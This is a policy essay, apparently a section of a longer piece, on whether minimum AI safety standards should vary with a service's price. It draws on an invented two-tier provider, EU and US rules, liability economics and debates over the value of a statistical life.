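Suppose the invented provider trained its own model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations and sells it in Europe and the United States. At the sample request length, it earns about $46 million a year from Standard and Economy together. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if a rule applied.

| Rule | Does it cover this provider? | Would Economy need its own tests? | Could it stop the sale of Economy? |
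|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Only for uses such as hiring or credit | Yes, unless one assessment covers both services | Yes |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes, unless it rebuts the presumption | Not automatically | Yes, through restrictions or a recall |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, the model and revenue are too small | Not automatically | Not because of a stated level of risk |
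| Illinois' SB 315 | Probably not | An auditor might ask for them | Probably not |
| White House Accord | No, it didn't sign | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No, unless it spends over $1 billion on research | Not automatically | Only at an imminent risk of catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, its revenue is too small | No | Yes, after certain incidents |

The furniture shop's use of Economy would not be high-risk in the EU, because helping customers with orders isn't on the list. If a bank used the same service to decide who gets a loan, the high-risk duties would apply to the finished system from December 2027, whatever the bank or the provider charged.

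The EU's systemic-risk duties are harder to apply. Economy handles 50 million requests a day, so its failures could affect many people, but a systemic risk has to come from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider would have to address Economy's extra failures if they were answers that helped with cyberattacks, but probably not if they were refunds paid in error, even if there were 300 a day. The example doesn't specify the type of failure, so it is uncertain whether the duties would apply.

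A recall could also be too broad, because the Commission's power applies to a model, and Standard and Economy use the same one. The Commission can instead demand safeguards, and requiring a filter on Economy would solve the problem without taking Standard away from its customers.

A larger provider would face a different uncertainty in California. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a model. It isn't clear whether a 4-bit version qualifies, since quantisation changes almost every parameter but may hardly affect general performance. Lowering reasoning effort changes no parameters, so it is even less likely to count.

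The outcome could depend on the provider's own promises. If SB 53 applied to a provider of its size and it had promised no more than 5 serious failures per million requests on any service, California could penalise it for selling Economy. If it had promised only to keep risks "acceptable", a violation would be much harder to prove. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Many of the 12 published policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed were already vague.

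## Should the minimum apply whatever the price?

Most laws leave providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. If lawmakers set a limit themselves, they would have to decide whether a cheap or free service may be less safe than an expensive one. The answer depends largely on who could be hurt, because a customer can accept a risk to herself in return for a lower price, but not a risk to a stranger.

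### Harm to people outside the sale

In an invented example, a safeguard costs $1 per user per month. On average it prevents $0.20 of harm to the user and $3 of harm to other people, such as the targets of scam messages written with the service. A user who considers only her own interests will decline it, because she would be paying $1 to avoid a loss of $0.20. But if she had it, society would gain

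$0.20 + $3.00 − $1.00 = $2.20 a month.

A scam costs its victim the same whether the scammer used a free plan or an expensive one, so harm to strangers is a good reason to require the same protection at every price.

This doesn't justify requiring every safeguard. If this one prevented only $0.50 of harm to others a month, requiring it would leave society $0.30 a month worse off. The requirement breaks even at $0.80 of harm prevented, and a regulator may not know whether a safeguard prevents more or less than that.

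Making the provider pay for the harm would avoid this problem. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, the economist Steven Shavell explains that if companies pay damages equal to the harm they do to strangers, they have a reason to take appropriate care, and their prices tend to reflect the full cost of what they sell. In the example, a provider liable for all the harm would make the right decision in both cases, without a regulator having to estimate anything. It would install the safeguard in the first case, where spending $1 saves it $3.20 in damages, and leave it out in the second, where spending $1 saves it only $0.70.

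### When the company can't pay

This works only if victims sue and the company can pay them. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows what happens otherwise. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when x + p(x) × h is as small as possible. But if victims sue with probability q, and the company's assets are y, the company minimises

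x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Suppose a cyberattack carried out with a company's model would cause $1 billion of damage, the company has $50 million, and there is a 50 percent chance that the victims will sue. The company will then treat the damage as if it were $25 million. A safeguard that prevents $3 of expected harm from such attacks is worth only 7.5 cents to it.

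Shavell notes that even a large firm can often do more harm than it can pay for. Victims may also fail to sue when harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. Both problems are likely with AI. Someone who loses money to a scam message will rarely know which model wrote it. A cheap service doesn't necessarily belong to a poor company, but a small firm that hosts an open-weight model may have few assets to lose in a lawsuit.

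The main weakness of regulation is that the regulator knows less than the company. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average harm. In an invented example, an accident would cause a loss of $4 million at service A and $16 million at service B, and a company that spends x million dollars on care has a 1 ÷ (1 + x) chance of an accident.

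| Rule | A spends | B spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, when each company can pay at most $4 million | $1 million | $1 million | $12 million |
| One standard based on average harm | $2.16 million | $2.16 million | $10.65 million |
| A separate standard for each service | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |

The single standard does better than liability here, but A spends too much and B too little. Separate standards, a simple version of a capability-scaled floor, do best, but they depend on the regulator measuring each service's potential harm correctly. If both companies could pay in full and victims always sued, liability alone would also bring the total down to $10 million.

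Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is often best. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If the threat is too weak to do this, liability adds no benefit beyond the standard. But in the game by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard for the firm that adapts a model could reduce safety.

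A tax on expected harm would work even if nobody sued, but the state would have to estimate that harm. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the lawsuits that victims don't bring. For AI services, such a tax would require the same difficult measurement of rare failures as a minimum standard.

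In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell argues that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well. By these tests, the courts can deal with a refund paid in error, but help with a biological weapon needs a rule that applies before the harm happens.

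### Attackers can choose the weakest service

If nine equally capable services would each cost $14,000 to break and a tenth would cost $58, an attacker who knows this will choose the tenth. A lower standard for cheap services would let attackers pay less for a service with weaker safeguards.

The other nine services' safeguards can still help. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which an attacker may give up, turn to something less severe, or alert security staff before finding a weak model. If each well-defended service has a 20 percent chance of ending the attempt for good, an attacker who starts with three of them has only a 51 percent chance of reaching a fourth. But an attacker who knows which service is weak can start there and avoid that risk, and a public ranking of safeguards makes the weak service easier to identify. Attackers may also need little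 expertise, since FAR.AI found that some successful attacks combined techniques that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes.

Downloadable models are a more serious difficulty, because users can remove their safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla report from September 2026 that put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A minimum standard for hosted services might therefore keep a new dangerous ability from attackers for only a few months. That delay could give defenders time to fix software or prepare for an outbreak, but longer protection would require rules for releasing model weights.

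The weakest-service argument also holds only if the services have similar abilities. A poorly guarded model that can't provide useful information about weapons is no help to someone who wants to build a weapon. The argument therefore supports equal safeguards for equally dangerous models, but gives no reason to require them for harmless ones.

### Would an informed customer choose the less safe service?

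Customers are unlikely to learn from experience which service is safer. Someone who sends the invented provider 20 requests a day would have a serious failure about once every 23 years on Economy and once every 68 years on Standard.

Even if the provider published the failure rates, she might still choose Economy. If each failure cost her $1,000 and harmed nobody else, Economy's extra failures would cost her an average of $29 a year. But she would save $83 a year on the price if her requests were as long as the sample exchange. A rule that removed the less safe service would therefore leave her $54 a year worse off on average. This is the strongest argument for letting safety vary with price.

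However, she may have too few options. With the filter from the earlier cost example, Economy would be as safe as Standard and would cost her only about $4 more a year, including the inconvenience of wrongly blocked requests. She would want that version, but a provider has little reason to offer it if customers can't tell the difference. A minimum standard can therefore help buyers even when all the harm falls on them, provided the regulator sets it at a level they would choose if they knew the facts.

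In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that a lack of information, or a bias such as giving too little weight to the future, could justify a safety rule. But he insists that a regulator demonstrate the problem rather than assume it. For AI, there is reasonable evidence that buyers lack information, since providers often hide a model's reasoning and precision. There is much less evidence about what buyers would choose if they had that information.

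A low price is also weak evidence that the user agreed to less safety. A person may use a free plan because she can't afford another one, without knowing that it is less safe. In the first example, the furniture shop chose the model for the woman with the cracked table.

### Is the same standard good for poorer users?

Letting cheap services be less safe would give poorer people less protection on average, but requiring equal safety could raise prices and leave some of them with no service. Lawyers and economists have argued similarly for decades over how much a regulator should spend to prevent a death.

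American agencies use a figure called the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. Agencies use the same value for rich and poor people, although poorer people are willing to pay less to reduce a risk because they need the money more. Sunstein (2004), in *Are Poor People Worth Less Than Rich People*, called the uniform figure "a serious mistake" and argued that it should vary, even if some people then received a lower value.

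The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost Benefit Analysis* objects that this would mean stricter rules for the benefit of the rich, such as a limit on toxins in caviar. Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality* (2023) argues that society has a duty to devote equal resources to protecting each person's life. On that view, the government's protection of someone shouldn't depend on what they can pay.

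Sunstein replies that equal standards can hurt the people they are supposed to help. He imagines a market with safe cars and safer cars, in which poor people buy the safe ones because they don't want to pay more. In another example, poor people value a statistical life at $1 million and rich people at $20 million, while the government uses $10 million. A rule that removes a 1 in 100,000 risk could cost each car buyer $100. A poor buyer would have paid only $10 for that reduction, so by her own valuation she has lost $90.

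But poorer people don't always pay for their own protection. Sunstein's 2023 article works through several cases that differ in who pays, and each probably has a counterpart in AI.

| Who pays for the protection? | Likely effect on poorer people | A comparable case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The people it protects | They may have to buy more safety than they want | Economy raises its price to pay for a filter that protects only its users |
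| Wealthier customers | They gain | Standard's profits pay for Economy's filter |
| The government | They gain, unless the money comes from something they need more | A public grant pays for a free service's safety tests |
| Rich and poor people together | It depends on their shares of the cost and the benefit | A filter stops scams that could target anyone |

The last row covers rules such as those for air pollution. In one of Sunstein's examples, poor people pay $392 million of a rule's $800 million cost and receive $20 million of its $1 billion benefit. In another, they pay $51 million of a $100 million cost and receive $1.96 billion of a $2 billion benefit. Both rules value every life equally, so a regulator can't tell whether an equal standard is fair to poor people without finding out who pays and who benefits.

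Hemel, in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, tests the dispute on a 2014 rule from the US road safety agency, which required rear-view cameras in new cars to stop drivers reversing over people. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, as the Department of Transportation assumes for other purposes, the rule hurts lower-income groups and helps higher-income ones. If every life has the same dollar value, the same rule, with the same effects on the road, helps lower-income groups and hurts higher-income ones.

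Hemel nevertheless defends the equal figure, mainly on practical grounds. Values based on what people would pay could make the life of someone in the richest 1 percent worth 9 to 18 times as much as another person's, and would signal to everyone else that the government cares less about them. Setting different values for different people would also require more data and leave more room for lobbying. A president who wants to help the poor usually has better tools, such as taxes. Hemel doesn't think the equal worth of all lives settles the matter, because equal worth could be measured in dollars or in welfare.

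He also cites Jeremy Horpedahl's research on American surveys from 1981 to 2002, in which people with lower incomes often supported health and safety rules more than people with higher incomes did. This is some evidence against the claim that poorer people want less safety, although survey respondents don't have to pay for the rules they support.

Taxes may not redistribute enough in practice. Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, says that in a country without an ideal income tax, spending more on people's safety than they would pay themselves might be justified as a way of helping them, though he considers this far from inevitable.

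When a safeguard protects other people, they can gain enough from it to compensate a poorer user. Suppose the service in the $1 example is worth $0.50 a month more to her than she pays for it. If its price rises by $1 and she gets only $0.20 of protection, she will stop using it. A subsidy of a little over $0.30 would keep her as a customer, and $0.80 would leave her as well off as before. Other people get $3 of protection, so they could fund the $0.80 and still gain $2.20. But if the safeguard protected only her, others would gain nothing they could use to compensate her, and she would be better off with the money than with the safeguard.

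### Weaker models and smaller companies

If the minimum standard rises with a model's capability, models that can't do much harm already need fewer safeguards, whatever their price. An exemption for cheap services would wrongly cover a dangerous model that its developer gives away and exclude a harmless one that sells for a high price.

Fixed costs are a better reason to worry about a common standard. They are hardest on companies with few customers, so the standard could protect large companies from competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, warned in Tom's Hardware against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". Leading American developers have been calling for more caution while cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher, finds the timing suspicious, though she also thinks the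 companies' safety concerns are real.

A company's warning can be true even if the company has a commercial motive for giving it. For example, a competitor may have reliable evidence that a model helps people build weapons. But the motive is a reason to have someone other than the company check the evidence and write the standard. Von Thun prefers rules from public authorities, such as the EU's duties for the most capable models, together with competition rules that stop AI companies from locking in their customers.

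A regulator could also reduce the fixed costs by running some of the tests itself, paying for them, or giving small companies more time. It should base this help on the company's size, not the price of its service.

### When should cost be no excuse?

A rule that applies at every price can still consider the cost of compliance, as the American airline rules did. Ignoring that cost needs a separate justification, usually that some harms are too severe to trade against money.

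Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can already justify spending a lot to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. It is worth having if it lowers the annual probability of the disaster by more than 1 in 10,000, but nobody may know whether it does. If one expert estimates a reduction of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, the expected benefit is $1 billion a year by the first estimate and $1 million by the second.

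Each side can therefore cite an estimate that supports it. A regulator who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right will calculate an average benefit of about $500 million and require the safeguard. One who gives the higher estimate only a 5 percent chance will calculate $51 million and reject the safeguard. Uncertainty doesn't always favour caution, but even a small chance that the higher estimate is right can account for most of the average benefit.

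The risk of irreversible harm strengthens the case for a strict rule. A regulator can later relax a rule that proves too expensive, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, or undo the deaths from an epidemic. Waiting is especially useful if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die because a useful medical model came out a year late, or criminals may exploit a software flaw that a restricted model would have found first.

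Cost estimates can also be too high or too low. The American road safety agency expected rear-view cameras to cost $546 million to $620 million a year and provide $265 million to $396 million in benefits, so a strict cost test would have rejected them. The agency assumed that most cars without a camera would also need a display screen. Hemel points out that almost all new cars now have screens, and that if the cars had needed only the camera, the cost would have been about $186 million, well below the benefits. He adds that manufacturers may have installed the screens because of the rule, so the agency wasn't necessarily wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, greatly underestimated the price of emergency lighting.

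Companies provide many of the estimates of what compliance would cost, and they can gain by exaggerating. If the minimum applies at every price, a company can't use an exaggerated estimate to escape an existing rule, but the estimate may still influence the regulator who sets the minimum.

Ignoring cost is easiest to defend when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and would be too large for the company to pay for. A developer that can't afford to keep its model from helping to create an epidemic shouldn't offer that model, however many people would enjoy using it. For smaller harms, a rule that ignores cost can waste a lot of money. If regulators required the $1 safeguard where it prevented only $0.50 of harm to others, society would lose a net $36 million a year on a service with 10 million users.

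### Five kinds of rule and three kinds of harm

A minimum standard also has to be better than the alternatives. The table compares five designs in three situations: someone uses a model to help cause a catastrophe, an adult knowingly accepts the risk of bad advice, and children use a free service.

| Design | Catastrophic misuse | Bad advice to a consenting adult | Free service used by children |
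|---|---|---|---|
| Single floor | Too weak for the most dangerous models or too strict for the rest | Could remove a cheaper service that she prefers | Helps if the regulator sets it with children in mind |
| Capability-scaled floor | The best fit, if tests measure capability well | Helps little if the harm is an ordinary mistake | Can miss harm that even a weak model can do |
| Disclosure | Doesn't stop an attacker, and may help one choose | Works if she can understand and trust it | Children may not understand it, and parents may not see it |
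| Liability | The damage may exceed what the company can pay | Works if she can prove what caused the harm | Pays only after a child has been hurt |
| Floor with subsidies | Helps small providers comply | She might prefer the money | Can keep a safer service free |

The required protection against catastrophic misuse should rise with the model's capability and be the same at every price. A subsidy could pay for a small host's attack tests, but the host should still have to pass them. Publishing the results would help buyers and regulators, as long as the testers withhold details that attackers could use. FAR.AI withheld some of its own attacks.

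The adult's case is different. Suppose a man asks a cheap service how to treat his own back pain, after reading a clear statement that it makes more mistakes than an expensive one. If he can sue when the provider has misled him, he may need little further protection. The provider must still keep any promise it made about safety, however low the price. But his consent covers only himself. If he uses the same service to work out a dose for his daughter, she bears the risk of a mistake without having accepted it.

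A subsidy could encourage a safer service for him without banning the cheaper one. Arbel suggests a tax credit of, for example, 10 percent for customers of certified AI services. At the invented provider's prices, that would be $1 per million tokens for Standard and 10 cents for Economy. The filter costs 5 cents per million tokens on either service, so the credit would be 20 times the filter's cost for Standard's customers and twice the filter's cost for Economy's. Customers of a free service would get nothing. A fixed payment per million tokens would suit cheap services better, and for free ones the government would have to pay the provider.

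Arbel prefers incentives partly because researchers don't yet know enough to write good standards. Many safety benchmarks largely track a model's general ability, so a better score may just mean a more capable model. That is a good reason to start with incentives where the harm is modest and the measurements are poor. The argument is less convincing for the attacks FAR.AI tested, since other companies already use defences that work against them.

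Children who use a free service can't consent in the way that the man with back pain can. They may also be unable to recognise bad advice, and their parents can't read every conversation. The rule requiring rear-view cameras is a useful precedent. The road safety agency adopted it even though, by the agency's own figures, the costs exceeded the benefits it could put in dollars. It did so because the victims were mainly children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who it argued had little control over the danger and were "not in a good position to protect themselves".

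The same reasoning supports a strict minimum for a free chat app that many children use, even if its model is too weak to help someone make a weapon. The provider might respond by asking all users for identification, or by closing the app to children, which would protect only those who don't lie about their age. Public money or revenue from adult customers could keep the app open to families who can't pay. The minimum would also need to limit wrongly blocked requests, because a filter that refuses every conversation about self-harm would turn away children asking for help.
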